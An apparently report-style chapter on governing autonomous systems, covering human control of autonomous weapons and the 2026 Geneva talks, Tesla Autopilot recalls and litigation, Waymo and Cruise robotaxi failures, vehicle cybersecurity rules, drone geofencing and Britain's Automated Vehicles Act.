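People cannot track and intercept a ballistic missile by hand, so removing the automation would not solve the problem. A better test of human control is whether crews can spot false alarms in realistic exercises. Examiners could mix friendly aircraft with failed transponders into simulated attacks and count how many friendly aircraft the crew spares and how many real missiles it lets through. A crew that approved nearly every alarm, true or false, would fail, even if it had the controls to stop an engagement.

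### The argument over human control

Governments agree less about human control of autonomous weapons than their similar language suggests. In 2019, the members of a UN weapons treaty agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use force, as CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) records. But responsibility can be assigned after someone is killed, so this agreement does not ensure that a human controls the weapon beforehand. Britain's policy includes "meaningful human control", but NATO's asks only for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to a comparison of several policies on The Cove, an Australian Army website.

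The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Its best argument is that a commander has to foresee what a weapon will do in order to obey the law of war. Nobody can judge whether an attack will harm too many civilians without knowing roughly what it will hit and when. That is harder to know with a weapon that picks its own target, because it may strike something its user has never seen.

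About 100 countries want binding rules soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on them in 2026. These governments have a good practical case for acting before the weapons are common, since an armed force that has reorganised around a weapon will be reluctant to give it up. They also argue that national policies are too easy to change. The Pentagon's directive is an example, since a president could simply order it rewritten.

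The United States, Russia and Israel oppose that approach. Governments that prefer existing law can point out that it already forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, whatever technology is used. They also reasonably worry that a badly drafted ban would prohibit missile defences, or automation that identifies targets better than a frightened soldier does. The White House memorandum, for example, says that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians.

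Existing rules did not prevent the Tornado deaths. The Patriot crew followed its rules of engagement and still killed two allies, because those rules did not ensure that it could check the computer's classification. A ban on weapons that target people would not have helped, since Patriot was meant to hit missiles. A treaty that only required a human to approve each attack would have allowed the crew to fire. For such systems, a treaty would be useful for its restrictions on permitted weapons, including what operators must know before they approve an attack.

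Another obstacle is that governments still have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, and a vague one would let each country exempt its own. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the American definitions need only an update.

### The 2026 talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. At the convention's 2021 review conference, governments agreed only to spend ten days the following year considering "possible measures", according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). An American proposal to work on a voluntary code of conduct won little support.

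In early September 2026, American and Russian delegates had several safeguards removed from a draft text that diplomats were negotiating, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. One would have required weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and another would have required a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the negotiations. If the report is right, the draft lost the requirement closest to the Red Cross's main argument.

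The next review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

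The result is slightly stronger than the 2021 result because the experts now have a deadline and an instrument to write. But decisions still require consensus. Activists quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and either country could do so in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. They would not need Russian or American consent and could write stricter rules. But neither country has joined those two bans, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably begin without them too. It could still change what its members buy and what their companies sell, but it would not bind some of the armed forces most likely to use the weapons.

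## How is misuse prevented?

Treaties and military directives govern armed forces, but companies and ordinary people own most automated machines. Keeping a commuter from trusting an automated car too much requires different safeguards from stopping a smuggler who builds an automated boat to carry cocaine.

| Who misuses the machine, and why | Main safeguards | Cost to legitimate users | Evidence that they work |
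|---|---|---|---|
| A user who over-trusts it | Plain names, driver monitoring, limits on where a feature works | Extra warnings; the feature is unavailable on some roads | Monitoring keeps eyes on the road, but nobody has shown how many crashes it prevents |
| A user who defeats a safeguard for convenience | Two independent checks, lockouts | Cameras in the cabin; some honest drivers lose the feature | Little public data |
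| An outsider who blocks the machine or jams its signals | Several kinds of sensor, remote staff, police | Delays and loss of service | Mostly individual incidents |
| An intruder who takes control | Authenticated commands, signed updates | Lost keys, slower repairs, higher costs | Strong mathematics, but little evidence from real attacks |
| An owner who wants to commit a crime or an attack | Registration, remote identification, geofencing | Paperwork and delayed flights | Useful against careless owners, weak against determined ones |

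### Misuse in a hazard analysis

ISO 21448 requires an analysis of foreseeable misuse. Engineers use crash reports, complaints and trials with volunteers to list ways people might misuse a feature. For each misuse, they work out what situation would make it harmful and what they could change in the design.

This illustrative entry is for a level 2 feature that steers and controls speed.

| Question | Entry |
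|---|---|
| What is the misuse? | The driver treats the feature as self-driving and reads messages |
| Why would someone do it? | The name suggests that the car drives itself, and it has made no mistakes for months |
| What situation makes it dangerous? | The road ends at a junction, where the feature does not stop |
| What is the hazard? | The car enters the junction at 60 mph with nobody watching |
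| Who could die? | The driver, and anyone in or beside the junction |
| Can the driver prevent it? | Assume not |
| What should the design change? | Allow the feature only on motorways; warn and then slow the car when the driver looks away; lock out repeat offenders; choose a plainer name |
| What should the maker measure after launch? | How often drivers look away, and how often they brake late at junctions |

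Engineers can count on the driver of a car with level 2 automation to correct some equipment faults, but not when the problem is the driver's own inattention. A manual that tells drivers to stay alert does not solve this problem.

Rough numbers help in choosing between the design changes. Suppose drivers use the feature for a billion miles a year and it meets something it cannot handle once every 50,000 miles, or 20,000 times a year. Suppose also that attentive drivers fail to respond in one of every 10,000 encounters, while inattentive drivers, who treat the car as self-driving, fail in one of every 20. If the inattentive drivers account for 2% of the miles, they would have about 20 crashes a year and everyone else would have about 2.

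Halving the inattentive miles would reduce the total from 22 crashes to 12. Improving the software enough to halve the encounters would reduce it to 11. But if drivers trusted the better software more and the inattentive miles doubled, the total would be 21.

### Names and advertisements

In 2019, IIHS published a survey of about 2,000 drivers who heard only the names of five driver-assistance systems. Almost half thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with a third or fewer for each of the other names. The survey did not measure how people drove, but it suggests that a name can mislead people before they get in the car.

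Tesla sells a driver-assistance product called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is more advanced than its Autopilot. In *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, Ott (2026) reports that critics think this name has lulled drivers into handing over control. Tesla replies that it repeatedly tells drivers the car cannot drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene. Drivers do receive these warnings, but they read them briefly and may then spend months in a car that seems to need no help.

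NHTSA has also raised concerns that the word "Autopilot" may mislead owners, according to CBT News. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the two names had been deceptive, and threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars. Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept the licence.

A plainer name is the cheapest safeguard in the hazard analysis. It may reduce the company's sales, but it doesn't disadvantage drivers. It will have less effect on current owners, because they have already formed their own opinions of what the car can do.

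### Lockouts and road limits

A lockout makes a feature unavailable to a driver who keeps ignoring its warnings. It may last until the end of the trip or for several days. The threat of a lockout also gives drivers a reason to respond to the warnings.

Some drivers try to satisfy the monitoring without paying attention. Designers can combine two kinds of check, such as a camera and a sensor in the steering wheel, and restrict the feature when the camera has no clear view. Regulators can also act against people who sell ways around the checks. In 2018, NHTSA ordered an American company to stop selling a device that suppressed Autopilot's reminders.

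Honest drivers whom the camera misjudges could lose the feature again and again. A camera that cannot read a driver's eyes through a pair of glasses will probably fail on the next trip as well. Three errors in a row are therefore more likely than if errors happened at random on one trip in 100, which would produce such a run only about once in a million. Makers need to give drivers a way to appeal and add a second check that does not depend on the eyes.

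In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 driver-assistance systems, including how they monitored drivers, warned them and responded when drivers ignored the warnings. It rated 11 systems poor and one acceptable, and gave none the top rating. The ratings are based on the safeguards' design and do not establish that cars with better safeguards crash less.

Limiting a feature to suitable roads does not require detecting what the driver is doing. A car can use its satellite position and a map to prevent the feature from starting on a road with junctions. The NTSB recommended limits of this kind in 2017, after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver.

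Ford and General Motors restrict hands-free driving to highways they have mapped, which annoys drivers on equally suitable roads that are missing from the map. The restriction removes junctions and crossing traffic from the hazard analysis, but it does not ensure that drivers watch for the remaining dangers, such as stopped cars. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened on roads where Ford allowed hands-free driving.

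### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 and eventually analysed 956 crashes. It set aside about half, because the data were insufficient, the other driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was irrelevant. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the remaining 467 into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
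- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

At least 13 of the Autopilot crashes were fatal and apparently involved foreseeable misuse. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did a lot of the driving and was easy to switch on, but did too little to keep drivers attentive.

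On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2.03 million American cars with Autopilot. Like most software recalls, the recall was an update that Tesla sent to the cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the update's five parts.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers may not realise that the automatic steering has switched off | An optional setting that switches off the cruise control at the same time, so that the car slows noticeably |
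| Autopilot works away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they switch it on | More monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on the cabin camera |
| Alerts are hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two of the models |

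Tesla did not confine Autopilot to highways. The update requires more of drivers near junctions, but they can still use Autopilot on roads that have them.

NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day into whether Tesla's recall had worked. It opened the second one, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), because cars with the update had already had 20 crashes of the same three types and the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns. Owners also had to opt in to one part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Philip Koopman told Transport Topics that Tesla had tried to do as little as it could get away with (*NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*).

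Twenty crashes in about four months cannot show whether the update helped, because drivers with the update might have had 40 crashes without it, or the same 20. To find out, NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage of cars on Autopilot with and without the update, and for the number of warnings and suspensions. That is the right evidence, but the public has not seen a result.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the cars (98.8%) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether the update works. In April 2026, RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a third-party list, still showed the inquiry into the update as open. NHTSA's last published position is therefore that the original design was inadequate and that it has doubts about the update.

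The agency has since turned to FSD as well. In October 2025, it opened an investigation into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road (Ott). In March 2026, it also moved a review of FSD in about 3.2 million cars to the stage that usually precedes a recall (CNA, *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*). In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson found three more fatal crashes in federal records in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on, though this does not establish what caused them (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

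### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Miami had to divide the blame for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he bent down to look for it and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. She died, and he was severely injured.

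McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. McGee told the court that he had trusted the technology too much.

On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. CBT News reports that the damages against Tesla were $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages for the two to share. The first two sums are compensation for the harm and make up Tesla's third of about $129 million. Punitive damages are meant to punish a company and deter others. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so the total of about $243 million is Tesla's alone.

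Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing among other things that references to its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

The attorneys general of those three states want the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, argues in another brief that Tesla did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment, and points out that the jury mainly blamed the driver (summarised in *WLF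 Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026).

The 67% is a weak argument against punishment because it reflects the relative size of two contributions to one crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved. A company could knowingly sell a dangerous product and still receive the smaller share of blame because the driver behaved even worse.

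A manufacturers' association argues more broadly that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). Makers of ordinary cars aren't expected to stop drivers from looking for their phones, but Tesla sold a feature that made doing so feel safer and let people use it on a road that ended at a junction. Benavides's estate and Angulo say the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

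It is hard to know whether McGee would have bent down without Autopilot. If he would have, limiting the roads where it works would not have saved anyone. But if he bent down because he thought the car would stop, Tesla could have prevented the crash cheaply with such a limit, since the car already had a map.

The two sides also disagree about how such verdicts affect later products. Trial lawyers argue that liability gives companies a reason to make safer ones, as Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*. A company that expects to pay only when regulators act would have less reason to add a road limit that customers dislike. In its latest request to the appeals court, Tesla again blamed McGee's recklessness, Curley reported on 9 November 2026 in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. The court had not ruled by then.

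### Outsiders who interfere

An outsider can cause trouble without hacking a machine. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set several Waymo cars on fire, and the company suspended service in the area. A robotaxi has to stop for anyone standing in front of it, so a hostile crowd can trap it and its passengers. Programming the car to push through would endanger everyone else who steps into the road. Better safeguards are locked doors, staff who can see the scene and call the police, and a fleet manager who withdraws the cars early. Withdrawing them also cuts off service to residents who had no part in the trouble.

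Ships and aircraft are more exposed to interference with satellite navigation. In May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea, and maritime analysts blamed GPS jamming. A ship can compare its satellite position with radar images of the coast, water depth, and its speed and heading, and warn the crew when they disagree. The warning is most useful near land, where radar can detect the coast. It will also produce false alarms, which are a nuisance to a crew on the bridge and a larger problem for one person ashore watching several ships.

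### Keeping intruders out

In 2015, two security researchers took remote control of a Jeep on an American highway while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. There is no well-documented case of a criminal killing someone by taking remote control of a vehicle, but one weakness can affect every vehicle of the same model, so a successful attack could be much worse than an ordinary crash.

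Command authentication lets a vehicle check who sent a command. The vehicle and its control centre share a secret key. For each command, the centre calculates a short code from the key, the command and a message number, and the vehicle repeats the calculation. If the codes differ, the vehicle ignores the command. A random guess at a 64-bit code has about a one in 18 billion billion chance of being correct. The message number has to be higher than the last one the vehicle accepted, so a recording of an old command does not work.

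Authenticating commands adds little delay, even under water. At 500 bits a second, a 64-bit authentication code adds about 0.13 seconds to a message to an autonomous underwater vehicle. A bigger drawback is that a crew who lose the key cannot command their own vehicle. Emergency stop buttons on the machine itself should work without a key, because a rescuer will not have one.

Authentication does not show that a command is sensible, because a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password can send a valid one. Designers can limit the damage by leaving out dangerous commands, so that staff can ask a robotaxi to pull over but cannot make it accelerate. They can also require a second person to approve any fleet-wide command, and the vehicle's run-time monitor to check every command.

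Software updates need stronger protection because they can change the monitor too. The maker signs each update with a private key that it keeps offline, and the vehicle checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures. The vehicle should also reject outdated versions, install updates only when parked, and keep a working copy of its software in case the installation fails.

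A signature guarantees where an update came from but doesn't guarantee that it works. In July 2024, a faulty but genuine update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A robotaxi company with 4,000 cars could send each update to 40 of them first, but a repair for a dangerous fault would then take longer to reach the other 3,960.

### UN Regulation 155

UN Regulation No. 155, in force since January 2021, makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it. A manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, that it has a sound system for managing the risk of attack from design to the end of a vehicle's life. It must also assess the threats to each type of vehicle, including those from suppliers' parts, and test its protections. An annex lists threats to consider, such as attacks on the manufacturer's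 servers, on messages to the vehicle and on updates. After launch, the manufacturer must watch for attacks, respond to them and report to the approval authority at least once a year. Regulation No. 156 sets similar requirements for managing software updates.

The EU has applied Regulation No. 155 to all new cars since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling its petrol Macan there rather than redesign the car's electronics to comply, so some people could no longer buy a model they wanted. The United States does not apply the regulation.

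Regulation No. 155, like the 2026 rules on automated driving, relies more on audits of the company than on a fixed test. Audits suit a threat that changes every month, since a list of required defences would soon be out of date. But nobody has published good evidence that the regulation has reduced attacks, and such evidence would be hard to collect because so few serious attacks are on record.

### Drones and the end of a geofence

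These measures assume that the owner wants the machine to operate safely. Small drones are a test of what a maker can do when the owner may not. In the United States, most drones heavy enough to need registration must broadcast their identity, position, height and speed, and the position of either the person flying them or the take-off point. This is called remote identification. As with a number plate, anyone nearby can read the signal if they have a suitable phone, but only the authorities can link it to the owner's name.

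Remote identification helps police find a careless pilot after a flight has gone wrong, but it does not stop the flight, and a criminal has good reason not to broadcast. It also depends on police knowing how to use it, and in 2024 the Government Accountability Office found that many of the forces it spoke to knew little about it.

Geofencing stops a drone from flying in restricted areas. From 2013, the Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of small drones, programmed its drones not to take off or fly in places such as airports. Users with a good reason could ask DJI to unlock a zone. In January 2025, DJI removed most of these limits in the United States and replaced them with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. The company said that American law had never required geofencing, that remote identification now gave the authorities what they needed, and that unlocking had delayed legitimate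 work, including flights by emergency services.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the change and said there was substantial evidence that geofencing had helped aviation safety. Four days before the change, a small drone had hit a firefighting aircraft during the Los Angeles wildfires and put it out of service for several days. The drone's pilot, who later pleaded guilty, had wanted to see the fire damage. A geofence can stop people like him, who mean no harm and do not check the rules.

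DJI was right that the delays were a problem, but it could have reduced them by giving emergency services permanent permission to fly. Keeping the hard limits around airports and wildfires would have been a small inconvenience to other users, and a warning still lets a pilot fly into these areas by mistake.

### Smuggling vessels

A geofence does not stop people who build their own machines. In 2022, Spanish police seized underwater drones that a gang had built to carry drugs across the Strait of Gibraltar. Each could carry up to about 200 kg. In July 2025, the Colombian navy announced that it had seized an uncrewed semi-submersible (a boat that travels almost entirely below the surface) fitted with a Starlink satellite internet antenna. It could carry about 1.5 tonnes of cocaine but was empty, and the navy thought that smugglers had been testing it.

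The smugglers built these vessels themselves, so no outside manufacturer could limit them. Their suppliers have slightly more influence. A satellite company can cut off a terminal, as SpaceX, which runs Starlink, did to more than 2,500 near suspected scam centres in Myanmar in 2025. But the company first has to identify the smugglers among its millions of customers, and a terminal on a drug boat may look much like one on a fishing boat. If it acts on weak evidence, it could leave an honest crew without communications at sea.

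An uncrewed vessel has no one aboard for a navy to arrest. An American law of 2008 makes it a crime to operate a stateless submersible or semi-submersible on the high seas to avoid detection, and its wording is broad enough to cover someone who does so from land. Investigators still have to find that person, but the seized vessel may help, because its antenna is linked to an account and its computer may have a record of where it has been.

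## What happens when a company operates its system badly?

A company can operate a well-designed system dangerously without intending harm. It may send vehicles outside their operational design domain (ODD), employ too few people to help them, keep them running after it learns of a fault, release a fix without proof that it works, or withhold facts from a regulator. Approving a design does not prevent any of this, because it happens after the vehicles enter service.

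### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars have software to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo described this fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the source of many of the dates below.

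| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then passes it with the stop arm out |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a news report of a case in Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the next regular update |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix |
| 20 November | Austin's school district asks Waymo to stop driving while pupils get on and off buses |
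| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to hold a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass two more school buses in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the recall worked |

By 20 November, the Austin district had counted 19 violations, including one in which the car drove on while a pupil was crossing the road. The district asked Waymo to stay away during school-run hours until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. It could not force Waymo to do so, because Texas law stops local authorities from regulating automated vehicles. A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

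Four days later, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, Topka (2025), asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped operating during those hours and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December, saying that high safety standards meant recognising when its cars' behaviour should be better (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). But every car already had the new software, so the recall did not change how the cars drove.

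Waymo had also fixed only one cause. It linked 12 citations to the fault, all from before 15 November, while Austin had counted 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. The district reported a 20th citation on 1 December, after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The 12 January violation followed a wrong answer from a remote agent, a problem the fix did not address. Waymo needed evidence that its cars no longer passed school buses, but it had evidence only that it had corrected a fault in the code.

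NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry, a recall query, covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

Austin's record gives that reply some support. The city recorded 20 citations in roughly 15 weeks of school. At that rate, it would have recorded about 27 more in the 20 or so school weeks between the end of March and early November. It recorded none, which is unlikely to be luck. However, a violation has to be seen before it can be cited, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. In a city without such cameras, a lack of citations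 would be much weaker evidence that the cars were stopping. Even if the cars now stop reliably, Waymo left the public exposed to the problem for months after it first announced a fix.

### Waymo and the freeway works

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars learned of closures, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

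On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or prioritised avoiding other hazards. A passenger told CBS News that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die when his car sped up in a construction zone that month with police in pursuit (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

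Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May, before it knew the cause. On 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June, 37 days after the pause. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July.

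On 14 August, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan, which covered a wider area and a new type of vehicle. The approval came less than two months after the cars had returned, though the commission was not ruling on the freeway repair. In September, Waymo added freeways to its service in Austin.

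In early November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driverless operation and testing on the state's freeways. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incursions had happened again after Waymo's earlier corrections, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

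Waymo replied that the Route 101 encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. It also suspended freeway driving elsewhere, although California's order did not require it to. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that freeway service had run in five of Waymo's 13 operating areas. Waymo continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on other streets. The ban was still in force when the company responded on 17 November.

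Waymo at first handled the freeway problem better than the school bus problem, because it stopped within a day. But it decided for itself when the repair was good enough, and after about four months its cars were again driving among construction workers.

### What Cruise left out

After one of its robotaxis accidentally dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, Cruise chose what to tell officials about it. The next day, its managers met officials from the city, the DMV and NHTSA. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. The managers tried to play the full video over a connection that kept failing, but did not mention that the car had moved off with the woman underneath. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left this out.

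Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise intended to deceive them. That conclusion is generous, because a manager who knows the worst fact about a crash and relies on a video with playback problems to show it has not told the regulator. In a later agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation.

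The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November. The penalties came the following year:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission
- $1.5 million to NHTSA
- $500,000 under the agreement with prosecutors, who charged the company but no individual

These penalties add up to about $2.1 million. Cruise lost about $2.7 billion in 2023, or roughly that amount every seven hours. The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of at least $8 million. Losing the permits did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer run its business. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing the cost and growing competition. The crash was therefore not the only cause of the closure, but Cruise never regained the position it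 had held before the crash.

### Five ways to make a company stop

Authorities and injured people have five main ways to act against a company that operates its system badly, but most take effect too late to keep a dangerous vehicle off the road.

| Tool | Does it stop the vehicles? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Not by itself | The company usually designs the remedy and judges when it is ready |
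| Permit restriction | Yes, within hours if necessary | It applies only where the authority has power |
| Fine | No | It may cost less than stopping would |
| Prosecution | Usually not, and it can take years | Prosecutors must prove a crime, and may find it easiest to charge a junior employee |
| Civil liability | No | Somebody normally has to be hurt first |

A recall still has some value when the software is already in the cars. It puts the company's account on the public record and gives NHTSA a promise it can check, which made the November 2026 query possible.

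In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA warned Waymo that failing to answer questions about school buses could bring federal fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million. A company that ignored a single request for a year would owe about $10 million. A company that answered every question would not owe this penalty, even if its vehicles kept driving past school buses.

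Civil liability would have done little in Austin either, because no Waymo hit a child there. It works better after a crash, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

A permit restriction is the best of the five for an immediate danger. California could remove Waymo from freeways without closing the rest of its service. The state's new rules also let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations and let emergency officials tell a fleet to leave an area within two minutes (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). A company that disobeys that instruction risks its permit.

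Koopman proposes a points system like the one for human drivers, in which repeated violations would force a company to stop operating or narrow its operational design domain (ODD). A fleet of 4,000 cars running the same software meets far more school buses than any person does, so 20 illegal passes are weaker evidence of dangerous driving by the fleet than by a person. To work for fleets, the system would have to adjust points for how often the cars face each situation.

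### Who answers under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act?

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the human driver's legal duties in Great Britain among three parties.

The authorised self-driving entity is the company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, that puts a vehicle forward for approval. It must make sure the vehicle drives safely and legally for as long as it is authorised. Safety principles under the Act must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

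A licensed operator oversees journeys in which nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to drive. It must detect and respond to problems during the journey, such as a car stopping in front of an ambulance.

The user-in-charge is the person in a position to control a self-driving vehicle that may need a human to take over. While the car drives itself, this person is not criminally liable for how it drives, but remains responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts. If the car signals them to take over, they become responsible for the driving once the allotted time runs out. This protects people from blame for the car's mistakes, though someone who responds a little too slowly could still become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

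In the January school bus case, the British scheme would hold the authorised entity responsible for software that could not recognise the bus, and the licensed operator responsible for the agent's mistake. Waymo could hold both roles. If two companies held them, the operator could blame the authorised entity for writing an ambiguous question, and the authorised entity could blame the operator's agent for answering it wrongly.

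The government can issue fines, order corrections, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give false safety information or withhold what they must disclose, with a heavier penalty if death or serious injury follows. Each company must nominate a person responsible for the information, who can also be prosecuted. A manager at a company in Cruise's position would therefore have had a personal reason to disclose the dragging.

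Most of this is not yet in operation. The government plans to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027. In 2025, it announced that it would bring forward permits for small passenger services to spring 2026, so that companies could run pilots without a safety driver before full implementation.

### The military's named duty holders

Britain's armed forces name the person who accepts a risk to life. They adopted this system after Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod crash. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues describe how it works in the Royal Navy. A commanding officer may accept minor risks, while serious ones go up a chain of duty holders, who may accept more risk the more senior they are. A commander who has to break a safety rule without waiting for consent is accountable for it.

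Waymo's recall reports attribute its decisions to a committee and a board, but do not identify who accepted the risk of driving past Austin's schools after the district had asked the company to stop. Under a duty-holder system, one person would have had to sign for that risk, and a serious enough risk would have required a more senior person's signature.

A signature is useful only if the signer understands the risk and has the power to stop the fleet. Autonomy makes the risk harder to understand. The navy has traditionally had one set of specialists certify that equipment is safe to operate and another train people to operate it safely. A machine that makes decisions fits neither category, and Spayne and colleagues doubt that staff who train sailors can judge an AI model's training data. They propose a third test, whether the system is "safe to operate itself safely", and expect some systems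 never to pass. They were still checking the idea in interviews with duty holders and engineers when they published it.

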